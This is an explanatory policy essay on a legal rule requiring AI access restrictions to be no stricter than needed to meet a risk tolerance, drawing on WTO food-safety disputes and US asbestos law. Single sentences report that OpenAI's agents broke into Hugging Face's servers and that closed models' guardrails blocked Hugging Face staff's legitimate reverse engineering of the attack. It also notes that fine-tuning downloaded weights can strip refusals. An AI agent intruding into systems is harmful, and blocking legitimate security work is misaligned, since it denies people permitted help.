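# Least-restrictive-measure requirements for access to AI models

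## What would the requirement oblige regulators and developers to do?

A least-restrictive-measure requirement is a legal rule that a safeguard must bring a risk within a stated tolerance and must restrict people's access to the source of that risk no more than necessary to do so. Trade law and chemicals law already contain similar tests. Applied to AI, the rule would govern whether a company may let anyone download a model, whether it must check who its customers are, and whether a government may order a model off the market. No AI statute appears to impose both conditions yet.

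### Weights, APIs and limits on access

For most practical purposes, a trained AI model is its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum of access, from models no outsider can use to models whose developers publish the weights, code and training data.

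An open-weight model is towards the open end of the access spectrum because anyone can download, run and modify its weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 this way on 16 July 2026. People often call such models "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that the term traditionally also covers code and data, which many "open" AI releases leave out.

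With API access, the developer keeps the model's weights private. Customers send requests to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (a way for one program to call another) and get answers back. Anthropic sells its Claude models this way. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic's control of the system helped it discover that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned their accounts.

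Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model, for instance to make it better at medical notes or at a minority language. It doesn't require open weights. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's API. But someone who has the weights can fine-tune without being monitored, and can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists what a developer can do while it hosts the model: update the safety filters, monitor use, revoke a customer's access, or shut the model down. The developer can do none of this to a downloaded copy.

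Developers can also restrict a model without withholding it altogether. Gating limits who may use the model. For example, Anthropic offers Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Capability restriction limits what the model will do for anyone. Tencent, for instance, reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026. Both examples come from Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

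A developer can also move a single model through several kinds of access in turn. The Chinese developer Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3, then widened access and opened an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, take the case as evidence that the useful question is often which channel to release through. (Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so this is partly a company's account of its own conduct.)

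### The procedure

Under the requirement, a regulator or developer would first list the feasible safeguards for the model, including publishing the weights without restriction and not releasing the model at all. They would then rule out every option whose residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguard in place, exceeds the tolerance. Of the remaining options, they would choose the one that restricts access least.

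In notation:

minimise R(m) over all m in F, subject to ρ(m) ≤ T

Here m is a measure, which can be a single safeguard or a package of them, and F is the set of feasible measures. R(m) is the degree to which m restricts access, ρ(m) is the residual risk under m, and T is the tolerance. ρ(m) and T must share a unit, such as expected deaths per year or the probability of a particular catastrophe. R needs no unit, because it only has to rank the measures from least to most restrictive.

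This example uses an imaginary model that is good at finding software flaws, with invented numbers and a tolerance of 5 on some agreed scale. The second measure in the table uses a classifier, a separate model that screens requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

| Measure m | Restriction R(m), by rank | Residual risk ρ(m) | Within T = 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 0 | 9 | No |
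| API open to all customers, with a classifier | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| API for vetted organisations only | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| No release | 3 | 0 | Yes |

The procedure selects the open API with a classifier, even though vetting would halve the remaining risk and withholding the model would remove it (if nobody steals the weights). Once a measure is within the tolerance, the procedure gives no credit for reducing the risk further. It also rejects a risk of 6 however large the benefit, whereas a cost-benefit test could accept that risk in exchange for much more access.

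Sometimes every option is struck out. In this example, that can happen only after the weights are public, because before release the developer can always withhold the model, and withholding always passes. Hosting sites may delete their copies, but Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall the copies people have already saved or rehosted. For a model that turns out to be unacceptably dangerous after publication, Tse and colleagues can only point to responses in the wider ecosystem. For the test to have any effect on open weights, a regulator has to apply it before the developer publishes them.

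*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) contains the closest published formula to a least-restrictive-measure requirement. It defines X as the breadth of access, from 0 (none) to 1 (anonymous download by anyone), and a ceiling B as the largest X at which expected downstream risk stays at or below a tolerance set by a regulating body. Finding the most access allowed under that tolerance is equivalent to finding the least restriction needed to meet it. However, the paper's rule is only X ≤ B, which a developer could satisfy by granting no access to any of its models, however harmless. A least-restrictive-measure requirement would oblige developers to set X equal to B.

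Toh and Jain consider it a mistake to lock down systems that pose little risk, and they would give a system that has met its tier's safety requirements the broadest access the tier permits. But their inequality does not prevent developers from over-restricting access.

### Two duties, and two parties to bind

The requirement would impose two duties on regulators and developers. Under the protection duty, their safeguards must meet the risk tolerance. Under the restraint duty, they must not restrict access more than is needed to meet that tolerance.

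Proposals for protection duties are common in the AI debate. The Tech Policy Press article *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the law should require developers to reduce risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish weights. Özcan and colleagues would have developers open a model only if there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks. Neither proposal would give anyone grounds to object if a developer closed a perfectly safe model.

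It also matters whom the rule binds. A rule on developers tests the company's own choice of safeguard. A rule on regulators tests their orders, which may go no further than the tolerance requires. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration discussed the kind of power that such a rule would discipline: NTIA's *Policy Approaches* includes the option of a government agency that must approve a model's licence before the developer releases the weights. (Regulators could carry a protection duty as well, an obligation to step in when a developer's safeguard falls short.)

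Two proposals would limit what the government can do without requiring companies to open their models. In *Responsibility follows control*, the founder of the Drupal web-publishing project proposes that a government could block a release only if safeguards in products and rules on their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. This condition comes close to a least-restrictive-measure requirement, since the government would have to turn to milder measures before a ban. The government would also need clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other existing tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving access to another country or channel. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing regime for weights should include free-speech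 protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

Suppose a company trains a model that converts recipes from cups to grams. Publishing the weights would leave the risk far below any plausible tolerance, but the company offers the model only through an API because it wants subscription income. It has met its protection duty, and the rule on regulators doesn't apply because no regulator has acted. The company breaches only the restraint duty on developers, if the law contains one. Now suppose the company decides to publish the weights, which complies with both of its duties, but an agency orders it to keep them private. The agency breaches the rule on regulators because its order is stricter than the tolerance requires.

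A restraint duty on developers, applied in full, would oblige a company to give away something it would rather sell. That matters little for a recipe converter, but Bengio and colleagues put the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Tse and colleagues come closest to such a duty. Under their framework, developers should proceed with full open-weight release when the risk is broadly acceptable, but the framework is guidance for developers considering an open release and has no legal force.

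A legislature could write a narrower duty that applies only when a developer gives safety as its reason for restricting access. This would not affect restrictions meant to protect trade secrets, but developers could easily evade the duty by giving a commercial reason for the same restriction.

### Why the question is live in 2026

Strong models are now available for download. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* reports that even sceptical observers rated Kimi K3 "pretty much on par" with the best public models of early 2026, though its developer, Moonshot, concedes that it trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In February, Bengio and colleagues put the lead of closed models at less than a year. By September, Mozilla estimated it at just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.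 The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but either would leave a regulator little time between a dangerous capability appearing behind an API and the same capability appearing in a downloadable model.

There is evidence of harm from both open and restricted access. Ding and Anderson report that in October researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's popular open-weight model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Restrictions, meanwhile, hindered Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. When its staff tried to investigate the attack with advanced closed models, guardrails meant to stop attackers blocked their reverse engineering as an attempted exploit, so they used open-weight models instead, CBS News reports.

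Governments have begun to restrict access to AI models directly. A government order took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce announced a draft export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. The draft could also restrict companies from deploying language models overseas if the ministry deems them "world-leading". Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world, has since released its newest flagship model without publishing the weights.

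In July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, and the number of signatories later passed 230. The letter, which Microsoft (2026) hosts, asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. But he also opposes a general prohibition, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) puts the two companies on the same side of that question. The companies haven't settled how much danger justifies how much restriction, and a least-restrictive-measure requirement would force somebody to decide.

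### Four judgements behind any answer

The answer in the table above, an open API with a classifier, could easily change because it depends on the tolerance, the ranking of restrictions, the evidence about risk and judgments about feasibility.

If the tolerance, T, were 10 instead of 5, the developer could publish the weights, while a tolerance of 3 would limit access to vetted organisations. Tse and colleagues observe that nobody has yet articulated risk thresholds specific to open-weight models, so there is no official T to put into the formula. The result also depends on which risks are counted. If only marginal risk matters, meaning the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technology already pose, the 9 for open weights might fall to 4 even though nothing in the world has changed.

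How restrictive a measure is depends on the user, which the table's whole-number ranking doesn't show. The table ranks vetting as more restrictive than a classifier, which is right for a casual user. But a security researcher at Hugging Face who could pass the vetting, and whose legitimate work the classifier keeps blocking, would find the classifier more restrictive.

The residual-risk column also needs evidence. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), one attempt to estimate such numbers, treats each release condition as a multiplier on risk. For an API limited to trusted customers, the multiplier is roughly a hundred times higher for states, which can pose as legitimate users, than for low-skill attackers, who rarely get through identity checks. The paper describes these values as prior guesses, not measurements.

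Better testing may not close the gap. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. The procedure requires showing that the risk is below a threshold. If Krueger is right, whichever party bears the burden of proof will often lose.

Feasibility determines which safeguards are in the table. Suppose the classifier costs more than a small developer can pay, or doesn't yet work well in most languages. A statute that counts only "reasonably available" safeguards might exclude it, while one that says "technically feasible" might include it. Excusing the developer from using the classifier would restrict users more, because vetting would then be the least restrictive measure that still meets the tolerance, and ordinary customers would lose access.

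## How does the test work in trade law and chemicals law?

The closest legal parallel to a least-restrictive-measure requirement governs trade in food, animals and plants. The Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, or SPS Agreement, is a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty that took effect in 1995. ("Phytosanitary" means related to plant health.) Governments wanted to remain free to keep out diseased meat and infested fruit, but an import rule with no real health purpose can shield local farmers from competition. The technical complexity of such rules makes them hard to challenge (Jean Monnet Program, 2025).

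American chemicals law used to contain a similar test. Congress removed it in 2016, twenty-five years after a court relied on it to strike down most of a ban on asbestos.

### The three conditions

Under Article 5.6 of the SPS Agreement, reprinted in FAO's *Introducing the WTO SPS and TBT Agreements*, a member state's health measures must be "not more trade-restrictive than required" to achieve its "appropriate level of protection". This level is the state's risk tolerance, which many members call the "acceptable level of risk", according to a note in the annex.

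A footnote to the article supplies the actual test. A measure breaches Article 5.6 only if there is another measure that

1. is reasonably available, taking into account technical and economic feasibility,
2. achieves the importing state's chosen level of protection, and
3. is significantly less restrictive to trade.

The complaining country has to establish all three. In the notation of the previous section, a government that imposes measure m is in breach if some m′ in F has ρ(m′) ≤ T and R(m′) significantly lower than R(m).

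Suppose the imaginary hacking model from the earlier table has a tolerance of 5, and a regulator orders its developer to serve only vetted organisations, which leaves a residual risk of 2. A challenger would point to the open API with a classifier, which lets in far more people and has a residual risk of 4, still within the tolerance. If the classifier is reasonably available, the order fails. The regulator could replace the order with something other than the open API. In WTO's *India* (2015), the Appellate Body, which hears appeals from the WTO's first-instance panels, calls the alternative a "conceptual tool". It shows that the existing measure goes too far, and the losing government can then choose any replacement that complies.

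Article 5.6 is weaker than a full least-restrictive-measure requirement in two ways. First, a measure breaches it only if an alternative would be "significantly" less restrictive to trade, so governments can use measures slightly stricter than the minimum. Second, it limits how strict measures can be but doesn't require them to be strict enough. A country doesn't breach Article 5.6 if its border controls let in more disease than its own declared tolerance allows.

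### A state must say what risk it accepts

The second condition can't be applied without a tolerance, and governments don't always declare one. In *Australia–Salmon*, decided on appeal in 1998, Canada challenged an Australian ban on fresh, chilled and frozen salmon. A 1996 report by Australian officials had listed five quarantine options for ocean-caught Pacific salmon, including heat treatment and a combination of certification, inspection, gutting and filleting.

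The panel reasoned that a country's existing measure must protect at least as well as the country wants, so it asked whether the other options would match the protection Australia already had from its heat-treatment requirement. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected this reasoning. The measure under challenge was the import ban, not the heat treatment, and a ban aims at zero risk. Australia had repeatedly declared that it wanted a "very conservative" level of protection, which would reduce risk to very low levels but not to zero.

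The test becomes circular if a tribunal infers the regulator's tolerance for risk from the measure itself. In the table, withholding the model leaves a risk of 0. If the tribunal concluded from this that the regulator tolerates only a risk of 0, every other option would fail, and no challenger could ever show that a ban was excessive. The Appellate Body avoided this problem by treating the level of protection as an objective and the measure as an instrument for reaching it, so the objective has to be set before the measure is chosen.

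Choosing the level of protection is the state's "prerogative", and the state needn't express it as a number. But the Appellate Body found an implicit duty to choose a level and to state it precisely enough for a panel to test alternatives against it. If a state fails to do so, a panel may infer the level from the measure. Otherwise, a government could escape Article 5.6 by not stating a level. Inferring the level does bring back some of the circularity, since a panel may infer a very strict level from a total ban if the government hasn't stated one.

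Canada still didn't win its Article 5.6 claim. The Appellate Body overturned the panel's finding of a breach and did not decide whether there had been one. It rules on points of law and can complete a case itself only if the panel's findings and the undisputed facts are sufficient. They were not sufficient here, because the 1996 report had listed the options without seriously evaluating how far each would reduce the risk of disease, so the Appellate Body could not tell whether any of them met Australia's tolerance.

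Australia lost on other grounds, including Article 5.5, which requires states to avoid arbitrary differences in the levels of protection they choose for comparable situations. Australia admitted bait herring and live ornamental fish on easier terms than salmon, although the evidence suggested that they were at least as risky. It lifted the ban in July 1999 and issued import guidelines. Taylor reports that a later panel accepted all but one of the guidelines' provisions.

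Article 5.5 limits a state's choice of tolerance. Without a limit, a state could choose a tolerance so strict that only a ban would meet it. Article 5.4 says only that states "should" take the aim of minimising harm to trade into account when they choose. The consistency rule in Article 5.5 constrains them more, because a government that claims to tolerate almost no risk from salmon has to justify tolerating more risk from herring. An AI regulator free to choose T would need a similar check, or it could hold open-weight models to a tolerance that it doesn't apply to equally risky closed ones.

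### Doubt about the risk assessment isn't enough

Australia had shut out New Zealand's apples for nearly a century when New Zealand brought its challenge in 2007 (MFAT, *Australia apples dispute*). New Zealand proposed a less restrictive measure for each of two pests at issue, fire blight (a bacterial disease) and the apple leafcurling midge (a small fly).

For fire blight, New Zealand proposed that Australia admit only mature apples without symptoms. Australia also wanted disease-free orchards and disinfection. For the midge, New Zealand proposed that inspectors examine 600 apples from each lot and treat or reject the lot if they found the insect. Australia required either a sample of 3,000 apples or fumigation of every lot plus a sample of 600.

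If sampling is random and inspectors detect every midge, the chance of finding at least one infested apple in a sample of n is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the share of infested apples. If one apple in a thousand carries the midge, inspectors would detect it in about 45% of lots with a sample of 600, and in about 95% with a sample of 3,000. The smaller sample therefore lets more infested lots through. Whether it lets too many through depends on how many midges it takes to start a colony and on Australia's tolerance, which was again a "very low" but nonzero risk.

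The panel sided with New Zealand on both measures. It first found that New Zealand had cast doubt on Australia's risk assessment. It then asked whether the milder measures "might" reduce the risk enough.

There were good reasons to doubt the assessment. For events that "would almost certainly not occur", the Australian assessors had used a range of probabilities from zero to one in a million, all equally likely, which averages one in two million. New Zealand pointed out that hundreds of millions of apples are traded each year, and at 200 million apples that average means 100 occurrences a year. Anyone estimating the chance of misuse per request could make the same mistake with an AI service that answers hundreds of millions of requests.

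The WTO's Appellate Body agreed that the assessment was flawed, and upheld the finding that Australia's measures breached the separate duty to base health measures on a proper risk assessment. But it reversed the Article 5.6 finding, because a bad argument for a strict measure doesn't prove that a milder one would be safe enough. New Zealand had to show that its alternatives would meet Australia's tolerance, and the panel had to decide for itself whether they would. The panel had held back because it thought it mustn't conduct its own risk assessment. The Appellate Body called this caution misplaced, since the issue under Article 5.6 is whether the government could have adopted a milder measure.

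As in *Salmon*, the Appellate Body then could not finish the case. New Zealand had argued that fire blight bacteria don't live inside mature apples and are rare on the outside, that the few on the outside would probably die in storage and transport, that clean fruit wouldn't pick up the disease on the way, and that surviving bacteria wouldn't reach a host tree in Australia. The panel quoted experts who found it "hard to imagine" that bacteria would reach a host tree. But the panel never stated its own conclusion about the overall risk, so the Appellate Body had nothing to compare with the tolerance.

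The panel had also asked its experts whether the milder measures would achieve Australia's level of protection, without telling them what that level was. The Appellate Body objected that scientists can estimate a risk, but whether the risk is low enough to meet that level is a legal question the tribunal must answer itself. This seems right for AI too. A testing laboratory can estimate how much a model helps an untrained person make a pathogen, but the regulator has to decide whether that is too much.

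### Using an international standard as the alternative

The United States avoided most of these problems when it challenged India's restrictions on poultry. India banned a range of poultry products from any country that reported avian influenza, even a milder strain. As its alternative, the United States proposed the recommendations of the World Organisation for Animal Health, which set out conditions for trading poultry products safely even when the exporting country has the disease. The recommendations covered eight of the ten product categories in the Indian ban.

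India told the panel that it wanted to prevent the disease from entering, but didn't say how much risk it would accept. The United States argued that India's level of protection must be "quite low" because its surveillance of its own flocks was weak. The panel looked at all the evidence, including the ban, and concluded that this level was "very high or very conservative". It didn't infer a tolerance of zero, because wild birds and smugglers carry the disease across the border regardless of customs controls.

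The panel found that the international recommendations would protect India at least that well and would restrict trade significantly less than a ban. India objected on appeal that the United States had assumed the wrong tolerance. The WTO's Appellate Body held that this didn't matter because the recommendations would meet a "very high" level of protection as easily as a "quite low" one. A challenger who proposes a strong enough safeguard therefore doesn't need to prove that its view of T is correct.

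International standards also help governments. Under Article 3.2 of the SPS Agreement, a measure that conforms to one is treated as necessary and presumed lawful. AI regulators have no standard of comparable standing that sets out the conditions for safely releasing each type of model. Until they have one, the parties to each dispute about an AI safeguard would have to assemble the evidence on the alternative from scratch, much as in *Apples*.

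### Asbestos and the "least burdensome" rule

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) act against chemicals that posed an unreasonable risk, with measures ranging from warning labels to a complete ban. The agency had to protect adequately against the risk using the "least burdensome" requirements. As written, the Act was closer to a full least-restrictive-measure requirement than Article 5.6 is, because it imposed a duty to protect as well as a duty to limit the burden.

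In July 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA issued a rule, *Asbestos* (1989), that would ban asbestos in stages from almost all products. It was the first time the agency had used this part of the act to ban a dangerous substance. Manufacturers and others sued, and in October 1991 the Fifth Circuit vacated most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The court didn't dispute that asbestos was a known carcinogen, but it objected to how the agency had arrived at a ban.

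The EPA had compared a world with the ban to a world with no further regulation. It hadn't evaluated the measures in between, so it couldn't show that they would all have been inadequate. According to *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act*, the court found that the agency had failed, among other things, to consider whether something short of a total ban could reduce risk by a comparable amount, to evaluate whether substitutes for asbestos were available for the products concerned, and to accurately assess the products' risks and the costs of banning them. The court thought the agency should have started with the least burdensome option and worked upwards, weighing costs and benefits at every step.

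A small part of the ban survived because the Fifth Circuit had held that the agency could ban products that companies had stopped making. The government had to go back to the court to ask what this meant for the first stage of the rule. The surviving ban could stop asbestos from returning to abandoned uses, but it did not cover most products still on the market.

According to *A Practitioner's Guide*, the EPA responded to the decision by saying it would re-examine the rules it was preparing for several other substances and rely more on its separate power over significant new uses of chemicals. Rothschild (2024) writes that after 1991 the agency never again tried to use the act to prohibit a chemical's use, and that people long considered the act a dead letter. Nakayama (1992) cites a report, published a week after the decision, in which environmentalists said the ruling proved the act inadequate.

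In 2016 Congress amended the act and deleted "least burdensome". The EPA must now decide, without considering cost, whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. If it does, the agency must regulate it enough to remove that unreasonable risk. The EPA still has to consider costs and alternatives when it chooses a measure, but it needn't prove that its choice is the least burdensome one that would work. In 2024 it banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still being imported. The ban is consistent with the view that the old phrase had been the obstacle, but doesn't prove it, because Congress also changed much else in 2016, including the role of cost.

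Some evidence suggests that the "least burdensome" wording wasn't enough on its own to defeat the rule. In 1988 another federal court had upheld EPA regulations on asbestos in schools, under a different statute, although the agency hadn't specified a single least burdensome response for every asbestos hazard. Environmental Law Reporter's *Safe Bldg. Alliance v. EPA* (1988) summarises the case. A regulator may therefore be able to meet a "least burdensome" requirement if courts let it approve several responses without singling one out.

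The lack of a fixed tolerance probably did more damage. Whether a risk was "unreasonable" depended partly on what it would cost to remove, so the EPA couldn't first settle T and then look for the mildest measure that met it. It had to estimate the costs and benefits of each intermediate option for each of a long list of products. Under Article 5.6, by contrast, the importing state fixes T, and a panel needs to examine only the alternatives that the complaining country proposes.

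### What carries over to AI

All of these rules restrain governments. Australia breached the SPS Agreement by keeping out New Zealand's apples, but New Zealand's growers would not have breached it by refusing to export them. The asbestos companies used the "least burdensome" rule against the EPA, and the rule did not oblige them to keep selling asbestos. Article 13 of the SPS Agreement comes closest to covering private bodies, by requiring states to take reasonable measures to make non-governmental entities in their territory comply. Trade law and chemicals law therefore offer precedents for limiting what a regulator may order an AI developer to do, but no precedent for a duty on the developer to limit its own restrictions, such as one that would make a company publish weights it prefers to keep private.

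The SPS Agreement does not apply to AI models either. Its annex limits it to risks from pests and diseases, and from additives, contaminants, toxins and disease-causing organisms in food, drink and animal feed. *Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (Prévost, 2003) gives a ban on asbestos products as an example of a health measure that falls outside it. Such measures come under other WTO rules, including the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers industrial and agricultural products generally.

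Article 2.2 of that agreement forbids technical regulations that are "more trade-restrictive than necessary" to fulfil a legitimate objective, and it lists national security as one. A country whose AI companies lost a foreign market might try to bring a case under this article. It would first have to show that a downloadable model is a product under the treaty. The agreement's rules are also less strict than those on food and disease, according to Prévost. Users and developers couldn't bring the case themselves, because only governments can complain at the WTO. They would have to rely on domestic or European law, such as EU proportionality or the free-speech tests of US courts.

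The tests also minimise different things. Article 5.6 minimises restrictions on trade, while the American rule minimised burdens on those it regulated. A least-restrictive-measure requirement for AI would minimise restrictions on access. Suppose a regulator could choose between an expensive classifier and a cheap rule that limits a model to a hundred approved companies. The rule might well be less burdensome for the developer, but it would shut out nearly everyone else. A legislature that wanted to protect the public's access could therefore protect AI companies' budgets instead if it copied the American wording.

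The method of the test transfers to AI better than the law does. An AI regulator could state how much risk it will tolerate before it chooses a safeguard, as the Appellate Body expects of states. It would also need evidence on each form of access. The Appellate Body could not complete its analysis in *Salmon* because Australia's report had listed the milder options without estimating how well each would work. A developer's safety report could leave the same gap if it described what a model can do but didn't estimate the risk that remains with a classifier, with user vetting and with open weights. To avoid the EPA's problem, a statute could require the regulator to answer only the alternatives that a challenger proposes with evidence that they keep risk within the tolerated level.

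Applying the test may take too long for AI. Australia took eight years to complete its risk assessment for apples, and the EPA took ten to write a rule that a court then struck down. Open-weight models may trail closed ones by only a few months. Under Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement, a state that lacks sufficient scientific evidence may act sooner by adopting a provisional measure based on the information it has, provided that it seeks the missing evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. An AI regulator with a similar power could hold back a model's weights while testers studied the milder options. This would delay users' access by some months, but a mistaken release could not be undone.

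A duty to review a restriction is useful only if somebody can enforce it. In 2020 the United States was blocking new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, and Third World Network reported that the body had issued its last ruling "for now". Without members, the body cannot hear appeals, so a government that loses before a panel can leave the ruling pending indefinitely by appealing. A temporary restriction on an AI model could also last indefinitely if the law named no court to end it.

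## How is the risk tolerance set, and do models already available count?

In a WTO dispute, a government has to say how much risk it accepts before a panel can judge whether a milder measure would be enough. AI regulators have published few such statements, so the closest equivalents are mostly thresholds that developers set for themselves. These take several forms: a yearly probability of harm, a capability used as a proxy for risk, a broad tier such as "tolerable", or a comparison with models that are already available. The form matters because a challenger has to be able to determine whether a given safeguard meets the tolerance.

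### Probabilities

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety, sets its risk tolerance numerically in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). A worker should normally face at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year. For members of the public, who don't choose the risk, the limit is 1 in 10,000. HSE calls a risk below one in a million per year "broadly acceptable" for both groups. It also considers an accident that kills 50 or more people at once intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year.

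An outsider can test a safeguard against limits like these. Suppose the operator of a chemical plant claims that a second valve reduces the chance of a fifty-death accident to 1 in 8,000 per year. A critic can use the valve's failure records and the number of people living downwind to argue that the right figure is 1 in 3,000. Waiting wouldn't settle the matter, since it would take about 15,000 accident-free years of operation to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 5,000. Both sides have to estimate the risk from its components, such as how often valves fail, and industry keeps records of these. AI developers have far less data. It's hard to say how many people who get a dangerous answer from a model go on to use it, or how many of those succeed.

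The HSE numbers wouldn't apply directly to AI models even with better data, because HSE wrote them for hazards that expose a limited group of people. If there were a 1 in 100 chance each year of a pandemic that kills 1 person in 100, everyone's yearly risk of death from it would be 1 in 10,000. That is HSE's limit for the public, but hardly anyone would accept it from an AI model. An AI regulator would need something more like the disaster figure, with limits for much larger disasters.

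HSE also sets two limits, whereas a least-restrictive-measure requirement needs one. Between the "unacceptable" and "broadly acceptable" levels, an operator must keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In the first section's example, an open API with a classifier left a risk of 4 against a tolerance of 5, and the procedure stopped there. A rule modelled on HSE's would also require vetting customers, which lowers the risk to 2, if that were reasonably practicable. A legislature that borrowed HSE's limits would have to specify at which one the restraint duty starts to apply.

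### Capabilities

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" one could open new routes. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make one from start to finish without human help.

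Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets similar thresholds. Its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers models that can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons and covers models that could significantly help a more expert team to cause damage far beyond that of past catastrophes.

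An outsider with access to the model could test whether it crosses the lower thresholds. For example, testers could give some novices the model and others only a search engine, and compare how far each group gets with a harmless stand-in for the real task. But this measures the model, and the requirement is about the safeguard. A model has the same capability whether its developer publishes the weights, sells access to everyone through an API or serves only vetted laboratories. A capability threshold therefore can't tell these options apart. (It can test a capability restriction, since that changes what the model is able to do.)

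When a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment. The risk tolerance therefore depends on what "sufficiently" means, and outsiders have no way to measure that. A regulator could partly fix this by applying the threshold to the model with its safeguards on, and requiring that novices who try to get around them do no better than novices with a search engine.

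For open weights, the same test would have to allow for anything a downloader might do to the model. Tse and colleagues propose that developers assess the most that a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning, whereas the developer of a closed model can assess the system as it intends to run it. They conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a given misuse threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. That seems reasonable as long as the difference in threshold reflects a difference in risk. A larger difference would be the kind of inconsistency that Article 5.5 of the SPS Agreement forbids.

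### Tiers

The framework by Tse and colleagues, published in November 2026, sorts releases into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is "broadly acceptable" both for the model as released and for versions others have stripped of safeguards, and the developer publishes in full. In the yellow zone, the risk is "tolerable" only with mitigations, so the developer stages the release, limits it to vetted researchers, or hosts the model behind an API while evaluating the weights. In the red zone, the risk is "unacceptable", and the developer suspends the release.

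HSE attaches numbers to the same three labels. Tse and colleagues instead recommend a holistic judgement, in which the developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it and what it enables them to do, and then asks whether these together exceed what society can absorb. The same model can therefore pass or fail depending on how resilient the receiving society is. Published weights reach every society at once, though, so it isn't obvious whose resilience should count.

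Some official guidance is vaguer still. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, tell developers to set risk-tolerance thresholds, and give as an example a passage from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The passage recommends that development and deployment stop when a system presents "unacceptable" risk, such as when "catastrophic risks are present". Every powerful model presents some risk of catastrophe, so the passage needs a further threshold before anyone can apply it. (The EU's code of practice leaves each company to write its own acceptance criteria.)

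A tolerance like this can't settle a dispute about necessity, because each side can choose the threshold that supports its case. Suppose everyone agrees that the imaginary hacking model has a residual risk of 4 with an open API and a classifier, and 2 with vetting. The statute says only that the risk must not be "unacceptable". The regulator orders vetting because it considers anything above 3 unacceptable. The developer replies that anything up to 5 is acceptable, so the order goes further than necessary. More tests of the model or the classifier wouldn't resolve this, because the two sides already agree on the risks. The protection duty fails in the same way, since a developer that wants to publish the weights can read "unacceptable" as anything above 10.

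Whoever interprets the word then decides the case. If courts defer to the regulator, the duty of restraint doesn't constrain it, and if they don't, each judge decides how much risk of catastrophe the country will accept. The statute can avoid this without specifying a number. Australia's "very conservative" level of protection wasn't numerical, but it did at least rule out some levels of risk.

### What a release adds

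A regulator can also set the tolerance for marginal risk alone, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what already exists. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus in favour of judging openness this way. Marginal risk can be negative, for instance if a release helps defenders more than attackers.

The case for counting only marginal risk is strong when a substitute really exists. If anyone can already download a model that finds software flaws as well as a new one does, limiting the new model to vetted organisations denies it to other legitimate users but doesn't stop attackers, who can download the old one. A restraint duty is supposed to prevent restrictions like this, which burden users without reducing risk.

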